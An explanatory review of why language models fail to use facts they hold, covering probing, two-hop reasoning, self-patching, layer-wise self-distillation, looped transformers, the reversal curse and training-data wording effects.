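# Knowledge that language models hold but fail to apply, and whether the failure is general

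## What it means for a model to hold knowledge and not use it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Predicting text well requires a good deal of information about the world, so during training a model acquires facts, rules of grammar and even professional guidance, but it does not always use them. It may answer a question wrongly even though another test shows that it holds the fact it needed. The knowing–using gap is the difference between what a test shows a model to hold and what the model uses when it answers or acts. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for this gap in facts added to models by further training, but it fits the wider pattern too. A model that lacks a fact needs more training data or a larger size, while a model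 that holds the fact but does not use it needs a better way to access it.

### How a model produces an answer

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any string of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that might follow. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of twenty tokens takes twenty passes.

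Most current language models are transformers, which pass tokens through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called its hidden state, that every layer updates. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, as *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small neural network then processes what has arrived. The last token's hidden state at the top of the stack determines the probabilities for the next token. Within a single pass, information travels only upwards, so a fact that first appears in a late layer cannot reach an earlier one unless the model writes it out as text, which then enters at the bottom on the next pass.

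The weights are the numbers that govern this computation, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. They contain whatever the model retains from training, which researchers call parametric knowledge to distinguish it from text supplied in the prompt. The weights have no index where someone could look up a rock band, so researchers must infer what a model holds from its answers or hidden states.

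Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text and has most of the factual knowledge the finished product will have.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same training on a smaller, selected set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. Researchers also use it to add new facts to a model.

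In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and training adjusts the weights to make such responses more likely. The rewards often come from problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics or logic puzzles. Post-training means all training after pretraining, including the stage in which developers teach a model to prefer some responses to others.

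Thinking is text that a model generates before its final answer. A user can ask for it in the prompt, or developers can train a model to produce it unasked. The model runs another forward pass for each token of thinking, and later passes can use that token, so the model gets more computation and more material to work from.

### Evidence that a model holds a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies 13 models using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It uses as an illustration the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, in August 1991. Its vocabulary comes from the study of human memory. A shorter account of the same work, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), defines encoding as the presence of a fact in the weights, recall as retrieving it without outside cues, and recognition as identifying it among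 alternatives.

The easiest test has the model continue the source text from just before the name of the club. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model usually gets it right in a setting of this kind. They turn thinking off, since a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts stored in its weights. The passages average about 116 words and contain many cues. A correct continuation therefore shows that the weights contain the fact in some form, possibly only as the ending of a familiar string of words.

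A multiple-choice question tests recognition. It lists the Boardwalk alongside three other plausible venues, and the model only has to pick the right one. Random guessing is right one time in four, and a model can do better by ruling out clubs that it associates with other bands.

An ordinary question takes away both the passage and the options. "Where did Oasis play their first show?" differs in wording from an encyclopedia article, and a model that answers it has recalled the fact. The change of wording turns out to matter little: Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between phrasings close to the source and conversational ones, and found no significant difference. Direction matters more. An article on Oasis names the band before the club, and a question that supplies the club and asks for the band runs against that order. Without thinking, GPT-5, an OpenAI model released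 in 2025, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when it reversed the order. On multiple-choice versions, the 13 models did as well or better on reversed questions. (The Boardwalk question is a slightly loose example, since other bands may have made their debut there. The benchmark's own rules would require an extra detail to single out Oasis.)

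Hidden states provide evidence of what a model knows that doesn't depend on the answers it gives. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to read a piece of information from them. For Oasis, they would run the model on the question followed by "the Boardwalk", then on the question followed by another club's name, and see which pairing the probe scores as more likely to be correct. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions and three models, and based a formal definition of hidden knowledge on the comparison. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it could not simply learn the answers to the test questions.

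One of their questions, which company produces the Volvo B58, shows how far the tests can disagree. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. The scores below are for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion weights.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Score when the model judges the answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
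| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

When Gemma 2 answers freely, it strongly favours BMW, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. When the prompt asks whether a given candidate is correct, the right answer ties with a wrong one. Only the probe ranks both right answers at the top. Its highest score is still below one half, so it succeeds by ranking the candidates correctly, without scoring the winner highly. Because a probe is itself trained, its success shows that the information is available in the hidden states, but not that the model's later layers use it. The test one accepts determines whether Gemma 2 "holds" this fact and how large any gap is between holding and using it.

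### Failures that look alike

A model that holds the relevant knowledge can still answer wrongly for several reasons. The simplest is that it fails to recall a single fact, even when the question requires no reasoning. For example, a model completes the passage about Oasis with the name of the Boardwalk, but names some other club when asked the plain question without the passage.

A model can also recall two facts separately and fail to combine them. It may correctly say that Sydney is in Australia and that Canberra is Australia's capital, but give the wrong answer when asked for the capital of the country where Sydney is. This is a two-hop question, and Australia, which the question doesn't name, is its bridge entity. Dai and colleagues measured the failure with biomedical and academic facts that their models had almost never got right before. They fine-tuned each model on pairs of facts,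 such as that a gene is active in the embryo and that a drug targets this gene, then asked which drug targets the genes active in the embryo. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the questions that combined two of them, so ignorance of the individual facts can hardly explain the failure. However, facts learned in pretraining may not behave the same way as these fine-tuned ones.

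Sometimes a model's answer contradicts a signal inside the model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports such a case in medicine, using physician-written descriptions of patients, some of whom were in danger. Given a random hazardous case and a random benign one, a probe on layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B rated the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time. The model's written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but the first figure measures ranking and the second measures detection. A probe that ranks well can still miss cases once someone sets a cut-off, so the true gap is uncertain, though a large mismatch between probe and answer remains likely.

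Finally, a model may state a rule and then not act on it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports a similar failure in a study of 14 models and 1,709 revisions of medical knowledge. All 14 models recognised revisions more often than they fully incorporated them. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, recognised the revision in 87.4% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 50.7%. These figures are only a rough guide to how often models state a rule and fail to act on it, because recognising that advice has changed is a little less than stating a rule, and full incorporation may demand more than obeying one.

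Failing to use knowledge is different from ignorance. A model that never learned where Oasis first played cannot recall it, however long it thinks, although it may sometimes guess the answer or deduce it from related facts. Ignorance is also still widespread. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) examines what five open models know of Arab culture, using facts from Arabic Wikipedia, and finds that all five models lack nearly all of these facts. The 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 knew almost twice as much as the 12-billion version but still lacked at least 80% of this material. By contrast, Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts in the team's own benchmark. The two studies used different models and different facts, which is a reason to test for ignorance in each case before attributing a wrong answer to unused knowledge.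 Failing to use knowledge is also different from withholding it, which happens when a model deliberately conceals an answer or has been trained to refuse, as in Jurafsky and Martin's example of a question about how to embezzle money.

### What it would mean for the gap to be general

A gap found in one model on one benchmark could be a quirk of that model or benchmark. Calling the gap general means claiming that it persists when something changes, and four things can change.

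The most obvious way for the failure to be general is across tasks. A model that fails on reversed questions about rock bands may or may not fail on two-hop questions, clinical advice or grammar. Testing this requires tasks that differ in kind, since a hundred sets of trivia questions are much the same task.

The model can also vary, in family or in size. A family consists of the models that one developer releases under one name, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, usually with shared design and data. Comparing sizes within a family therefore keeps many other things constant. In the medical study, moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 improved both recognition and full incorporation, but the gap between them went from 36.7 to 34.5 points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from no change. Comparisons between families are harder to interpret. Gekhman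 and colleagues found that their probe measured an average of 57% more knowledge than the best outward test in Gemma, but only 14% more in Llama. They name training data, training methods and architecture as possible reasons, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

A model's architecture is the design of its computation, and training fills in the weights. Transformers look back at every token, while state-space models carry a running summary of the text forward. Hybrids mix the two, and diffusion models refine many tokens together where a transformer usually writes from left to right. Different families very often share an architecture, because a developer can adopt a published design and train it from scratch on other text. Gaperon, for instance, uses the Llama architecture, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* notes, and *LLM Unlearning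 Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes both the GPT and Llama series as predominantly transformers. Dai and colleagues describe their results as holding across architectures, but their models, Qwen and Llama, are both transformers. The results are evidence about different families and don't show whether the finding holds for other architectures.

A model's training pipeline consists of its pretraining data and their order, its fine-tuning and its reinforcement learning. One simple way to vary the pipeline is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) does this for grammar in six model families. It finds that models show more grammatical knowledge when it is measured directly than when they have to articulate it through the chat interface. Base models have such a gap too, so post-training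 cannot be its only source. Pretraining is much harder to vary, since few groups can afford to train a large model twice with a single change.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations of the gap. The first is that a fact is stored in layers from which it does not reach the layers that carry out the reasoning. The second is that a model can use a fact only in the directions, contexts and combinations that its training text prepared it for. The third is that the model fails to recall the fact, which thinking can often fix by bringing up related material until the fact surfaces. The fourth is that part of the gap may come from how researchers measure it, for example when they use an easy test to check whether a model holds a fact and a hard test to check whether it can use it. More than one explanation may fit the same wrong answer. If the training text nearly always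 names Oasis before the Boardwalk, that could be why the model fails the reversed question, and a few lines of thinking about Manchester bands might still help it recall the name.

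## The view that stored facts do not reach the layers that reason

Suppose a model has to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing out any reasoning first. Within a single forward pass, it must identify the bridge entity, John Lennon, and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. Information only moves up through the layers, so the second lookup cannot happen if the fact about the marriage is stored in layers below the one where Lennon's name first emerges. The model then correctly answers who performed Imagine and who Lennon's wife was when asked separately, but fails on the combined question unless it can write out Lennon's name first.

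Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this problem depth-local storage in *DiscoLoop*. A model could avoid it by storing a copy of every fact at several depths, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. If a fact appears only on its own in the training text, one copy in the early layers is enough to predict that text.

### Early evidence from pretrained models

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) searched six Llama and Pythia models for the two lookups. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, a model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" had probably linked the song to the spouse without going through Lennon. To study failures, they kept only questions where the model could produce each fact on its own.

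Biran and colleagues used a method from *Patchscopes* (2024) to find out when the bridge entity appears. The method copies a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the state represents. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the state contained information about him. At the end of a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine", they could read out the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer usually emerged at the last word of the prompt, some layers higher up.

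The model should then fail when the bridge entity appears too late. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it did not. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, it appeared about two layers later in the failures. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so lateness cannot be the whole explanation.

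The team's main test was back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer of the same prompt and ran the model from there, so the state passed through more layers. This corrected between 32 and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers tried many choices of layers for each question and counted it as corrected if any of them worked.

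### New facts that models recall but cannot combine

Nobody knows exactly how often, or in what contexts, the facts about Lennon appeared in a pretrained model's training data. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by adding facts through fine-tuning. They used six models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered no more than 6% of a sample of the single-fact questions, and the questions that combined facts never appeared in training.

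The study measures the knowing–using gap in two ways. Let A_mem(t) be the share of the injected facts that a model recalls after t epochs, or passes through the training examples, and let A_gen(t) be its accuracy on the questions that need those facts. The accuracy gap compares the two at the last epoch, T_max:

ΔA = A_mem(T_max) − A_gen(T_max)

The time lag is the delay between memorising the facts and being able to use them:

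ΔT = T_gen − T_mem

T_mem is the first epoch at which the model recalls the injected facts, and T_gen is the start of the first run of ten consecutive epochs in which it answers the combined question correctly. The average lag between them excludes models that never have such a run. Training lasted 30 epochs in these experiments, so the average also excludes any model that first succeeded after epoch 21. It therefore understates how long models take to use what they have memorised.

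The combined questions are either chaining or intersection questions. A chaining question is a two-hop question, such as the one about drugs that target genes active in the embryo. An intersection question asks what two things have in common. For example, a model learns separately that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone, and then has to name the protein that carries both. It can answer correctly by recalling only one of these facts, so success on intersection questions is weak evidence that a model can combine facts.

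Dai and colleagues also compared two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each of the main weight matrices. The correction to a matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so W becomes W + BA. At the setting used here, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The results below come from runs that injected only the facts needed for one question.

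| Model and method | Chaining: final accuracy | Chaining: lag in epochs | Intersection: final accuracy | Intersection: lag in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | 32% | 6.0 | 85% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full | 61% | 2.1 | 91% | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 30% | 4.6 | 88% | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, full | 32% | 5.5 | 92% | 10.1 |

The models memorised the facts in two or three epochs with full fine-tuning and in about ten with LoRA. Memorising the facts faster did not reliably make the models better at using them. Full fine-tuning nearly doubled chaining accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B but barely changed it in Llama-3.2-3B. On intersection questions, full fine-tuning made little difference to final accuracy but made the lag considerably longer.

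Chaining was much worse when the researchers injected 1,000 biomedical facts at once with LoRA. Recall stayed near 99%, while chaining accuracy ranged from 8 to 18% across the six models. Stricter marking explains part of the drop, since the single-question runs accepted any output that contained the right answer. The number of facts and the size of the model made little difference. Qwen2.5-3B's chaining accuracy stayed within the same range whether it learned 100 facts or 10,000, and all six models scored between 5 and 8% on the academic facts.

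### Self-patching

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the model, Dai and colleagues adapted back-patching into a method they call self-patching. They run the fine-tuned model on a chaining question and save one layer's hidden states for the entity that the question names, such as "embryo". Then they run the same question again, overwrite the hidden states of "embryo" at a chosen layer with the saved ones, let the remaining layers finish the pass, and check the answer. They repeat this for every pair of source and target layers, which makes 1,296 pairs for the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B.

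Dai and colleagues repeated the scan during training. Before a model had memorised the facts, moving its hidden states rarely helped. Around the time of memorisation, some moves began to produce the right answer, although the model still failed without help. In runs that eventually succeeded, the working pairs spread across the map until the model needed no move. At the moment of memorisation, 73% of 26 such runs with Llama-3.1-8B had a fully effective move, but the model could answer unaided in only 12%. Working pairs also appeared in runs that never succeeded, but they stopped spreading. Dai and colleagues suggest that training stalls because a model that already recalls its facts makes almost no errors to learn from.

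They call their explanation knowledge–circuit misalignment. Fine-tuning puts a new fact wherever the model can most easily recall it, often in very early or very late layers, and the middle layers that combine facts do not receive it in a usable form. The table shows the evidence from the runs with 1,000 biomedical facts. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Model | Recall of single facts | Chaining, unaided | Chaining, thinking prompt | Chaining, unrelated patch | Chaining, self-patching |
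|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | – | – | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | – | 20.7% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | – | – | 45.8% |

Self-patching also raised chaining on the academic facts, from 5–8% to 18–31%, and brought intersection accuracy above 90% in both domains.

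The successful moves do not quite fit the original depth argument. The best targets were all middle layers, but the best sources formed two clusters, one late and one early. Moving a late state down to the middle gives the model access to information that came too late, but moving an early state up to the middle skips layers, so it cannot help by giving the model more layers in which to use the information. Dai and colleagues conclude that the information does not simply arrive too late. Perhaps the layers in between make a usable state less usable.

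In one control, Dai and colleagues asked the models to reason in two written steps (chain-of-thought prompting). This helped less than self-patching, which they take as evidence that a better prompt cannot explain the gains from self-patching. But their own view does not easily explain the result either. If the only obstacle were the route between layers, writing down the bridge entity should remove it, and Qwen2.5-7B, which recalls 99.6% of the single facts, should answer nearly every chaining question. It scored 39%. The marking may partly explain the low score, since it rejected any answer without the right label, and the same prompt cut the model's intersection score from 77% to 40%. It is also possible that the model can recall a fact only when asked a question like the one it was trained on. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained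 models on 30 paraphrases of each question about invented facts, and those models did well on two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Some of the failures that Dai and colleagues attribute to routing may therefore be failures of recall.

As a further control, the researchers tested which word matters in about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised its facts but never learned to use them. Moving the states of the named entity recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 40% for the last token and 14% for a token at a random position, so the effect depends heavily on the entity. They also took the entity's state from the simple training question and inserted it into the chaining question. The same layer pairs tended to work, and pure noise would not produce the correlation of 0.80 between the two maps.

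### How much the choice of layers contributes

The self-patching scores depend on choosing the best layers after seeing the answers. According to the study's appendix, a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer, so different questions can use different pairs. Dai and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound on what relocation could achieve.

The control with unrelated patches took the entity's state from another, randomly drawn question and inserted it at the same layer it came from. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers could therefore choose the best of only 36 attempts for the control, compared with 1,260 for self-patching, excluding self-patches that changed nothing.

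The unrelated patches fixed about 8% of the questions that Qwen2.5-3B had failed. If every attempt had the same small, independent chance of success, 1,260 attempts would fix about 94% of the failures by luck, while self-patching fixed 48%. Real attempts are far from independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar states, so luck must account for much less than this rough calculation suggests, but the control cannot show how much less. A fair comparison would try unrelated states across all pairs of layers, or choose one pair on half of the questions and test it on the other half.

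The consistent maps and the importance of the entity token make it likely that relocation has a real effect. The size of that effect is much less certain, and the jump from 11 to 54% does not measure the share of failures that bad routing causes.

### Building the relocation into training

Layer-wise self-distillation, the remedy that Dai and colleagues propose, avoids choosing layers question by question. During fine-tuning, it pulls the entity's hidden state in a middle layer towards its state in a later layer. The extra loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

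L_align = the average of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖² over the entity's tokens

where h_mid and h_late are the two hidden states and the double bars measure length. Dividing by the size of the late state makes the loss comparable between models. The total loss is

L = L_answer + λ · L_align

where L_answer is the usual penalty for failing to predict the right answer and λ sets the weight of the alignment. The method treats h_late as a fixed target, so the alignment changes only the layers up to the middle one. Training still uses only single facts, and nobody intervenes when the model answers the test questions.

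The researchers used the layers halfway and three-quarters of the way up the model. With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5 to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B, a relative gain of about 95% in both. In the two Llama 3.2 models, it rose from 8.9 to 10.6% and from 13.2 to 15.7%, a relative gain of about 20%. The method did better in all 12 comparisons between matched runs, and recall stayed near 98% or higher.

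The difference may arise because the researchers chose the layers in a trial on Qwen2.5-3B and used layers at the same relative depths in the other models. Llama may store or combine facts at different depths. However, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained just as much as Qwen2.5-3B without a separate layer search, so the choice works for at least one other model in the Qwen family.

Another possibility is that misalignment causes a smaller share of the failures in Llama. Self-patching, which did search every pair of layers in every model, also recovered less in Llama-3.2-3B than in Qwen2.5-3B. The alignment succeeded in both families. With λ = 1, the relative distance between the two layers' states fell from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001, even on chaining questions not seen in training. In Llama, then, the method removed the mismatch it targeted, but chaining hardly improved. A layer search on Llama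 would help to separate the two explanations. For now, the remedy is good evidence for misalignment in Qwen, although more than 80% of the chaining questions still failed there. It is much weaker evidence for a mechanism that both families share.

The trial runs on Qwen2.5-3B also cast doubt on the idea that the benefit comes from delivering late information sooner. If it did, the direction of the pull should matter, but pulling layer 11 towards the later layer 18 lifted chaining from 10.2% to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 lifted it to 15.9%. These results suggest that chaining improves when different layers represent an entity in a similar way.

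### The order of the layers and the form of the bridge entity

Balesni and colleagues tested the depth argument. They reasoned that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, two facts would be in the right order about half the time. Bad ordering alone should therefore leave two-hop accuracy at 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts in more than one place. But when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and three other models on invented facts about spouses and birthplaces, accuracy without step-by-step reasoning stayed at chance.

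They then forced the right order on Llama 3 8B by training the first fact of each pair into the lower layers and the second into the layers above, keeping the rest of the model frozen each time. Accuracy remained close to chance, so correct ordering was not enough. However, the staged training also damaged recall of the single facts, which makes the test less clean.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and many two-hop questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions, but it consistently failed when the second fact was one of those held out. It had identified the bridge entity by layer 5. On single-fact questions, the lower layers had already found the answer by that point and the upper layers only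 had to turn it into output, so the upper layers never learned to look up the held-out facts.

This supports the depth argument, and so does the repair. Zhang and colleagues ran the same four layers twice, in what is called a looped transformer, so that the second lookup could use everything the first could. Accuracy on questions with a reserved second fact rose from near chance to 97% when the first fact was ordinary and to 84% when both were reserved. In a version with natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped model reached 79% and 66% on the same two kinds of question.

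Looping worked less well on a harder test by Fu and colleagues, in which none of the entities had appeared in a two-hop training example. Their looped model got only 8.3% right. The first loop had nearly always identified the bridge entity, and the second loop had access to all the facts, so the model's depth could not explain the failure. The problem was that the hidden state for the bridge entity only weakly resembled that entity's embedding, the standard list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. When the researchers mixed the two in roughly equal parts between the loops, accuracy approached 100% without further training.

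Balesni and colleagues had suspected something similar. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" produces Hay as an output, but to find Hay's birthplace it must use Hay as an input, and training on separate facts never requires the two forms to match. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a simple fix for small models, which is to add training examples in which the model only repeats an entity. This teaches the model to connect the two forms, and two-hop answers improve.

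These repairs may not carry over to ordinary language models. The small models in such studies usually learn to predict only the answer, while a language model learns to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained three designs to predict every token: a standard transformer, a looped transformer, and DiscoLoop, the repaired design from Fu and colleagues. All three failed on nearly every question whose bridge entity had not appeared in two-hop training. A design that passes the bridge entity on as an embedding did better for a while, then declined even though it still recalled both facts.

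*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that, even at the larger scale of eight billion weights, the ability to give two-hop answers without thinking barely emerges, whatever the model's architecture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, does much better than earlier models on multi-step look-ups without thinking, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covers reports that Astra uses a form of looping. That fits the depth argument, but Astra differs from earlier models in many other ways.

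*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against a strict sequence of lookups. The study examined questions with up to four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On two-step questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. On four-step questions, the final answer could be read from Llama at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. If so, back-patching might work by giving a model another chance to recall something, whatever the order of the layers. But an answer that appears so early could also reflect a direct association with words in the question, so models may still look up facts step by step when no such association exists.

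### Whether injected facts behave like pretrained ones

Most of the strongest evidence for this view concerns facts that researchers added to a finished model or taught to a very small one. Balesni and colleagues found that how a model learned a fact makes a large difference. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked a question that also required a real fact from pretraining, such as who created that language. Without writing out its reasoning, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly, against almost none when both facts were new. It knew only about 65% of the real facts when asked directly, so it was combining perhaps a third of the pairs available to it. A fact from pretraining can evidently serve as the second step more easily than one from fine-tuning. The researchers ruled out differences in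 learning rate, training length and paraphrasing as the cause, but could not explain the result.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), which tested medical terms and their identifiers, also concludes that fine-tuning is better at strengthening facts a model already half knows than at adding wholly new ones. Dai and colleagues deliberately chose facts that their models did not know, so they may have measured the gap where it is widest. For pretrained facts, the closest evidence is the older study by Biran and colleagues, which has the same weakness of choosing the best layers after seeing the results.

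Even so, models can also fail to use facts they learned in pretraining. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught a model arbitrary labels that followed a hidden rule, such as "crab" for Paris and other European cities, and tested whether it would give Munich the same label. Many facts that the model could recall did not support this generalisation. The model was more likely to succeed when a simple linear formula could easily extract the shared property, here the continent, from its hidden states before fine-tuning. This link held after the researchers accounted for recall accuracy and for how often the cities appeared in the pretraining text. The result concerns how a model represents a fact and does not show that the fact sits in the wrong layer.

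## The view that training data decide which facts can be used

Zhang and colleagues built a small transformer that never learned to use a reserved fact as the second step of a two-hop question. They traced this failure to the upper layers, but the training questions had also never used those facts as a second step. On the data view, this is an example of a general rule that a model can use a fact only in the ways it was used in training. A model trained on many sentences saying that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk has mostly been trained to produce the club's name after the band's.

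The argument starts from what pretraining rewards. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, training reduces the loss

L = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gives the second token after seeing the first. Suppose the text reads "A is B", where A is a name and B a description. The loss falls when the model gives B a higher probability after A. No term covers the probability of A after B, because the text never presents them in that order. The name does have a term of its own, but at that point the model has not yet seen the description. Training might still strengthen the reverse link by accident, if the model stored both directions in the same weights, but the loss does not require it.

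### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether this happens. They invented facts about celebrities, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, and thirty others always with the description first, each in 30 wordings. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

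The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did well on new questions that followed the trained order. It produced the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions and the right description for 50% of the names, a harder task because the wording had to match exactly. When the questions reversed that order, it scored 0.1% and 0%. Partial learning may not show up in accuracy, so the team also checked whether the right name had become more probable than a random one. They found no difference in twelve statistical tests across four model sizes. A larger dataset, other training settings and a switch to Llama 1 did not change the result.

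The models inferred "B is A" without trouble when "A is B" was in the prompt, so they could handle the logic. They failed only when they had to retrieve the fact from their weights. Berglund and colleagues briefly suggest that an update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the update is based only on the current prediction.

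They found a similar asymmetry in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could name their celebrity child only 33% of the time. Text about famous families probably tends to start with the famous person, but the researchers could not check this because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have withheld information about private individuals, but that can't be the whole explanation because Llama 1 base models, which had no post-training, showed the same pattern.

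The problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few items receive most of the mentions and most receive very few. A rarely mentioned fact may appear in only one order, even in a very large collection. Their remedy is to train a model on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks without changing the model's design. The gap that Calderon and colleagues measured in GPT-5 was much smaller, as one would expect if newer training sets give more facts in both orders. Even when models fail to recall a reversed fact, they often recognise it in a list of options.

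### Several wordings of one fact

Training can also make a fact usable only in the context where it appeared. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in 2023 in two earlier parts of *Physics of Language Models*. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one sentence each on the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small transformer from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it with the same questions about the other half. By then the model had been trained on every biography and had learned to answer this kind of question, so a wrong answer could only mean that it failed to retrieve the fact.

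When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Even this figure flatters it. The model got a third of the birth dates right, and the birth date always came directly after the name. For the place of work, anyone who always guesses New York is right 13.7% of the time. A larger model that read each biography 1,350 times failed too. Varying the biographies made a very large difference:

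| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five with the same sentences, each in a different order | 70% |
| Five with different wordings, in fixed order | 41% |
| Five with different wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

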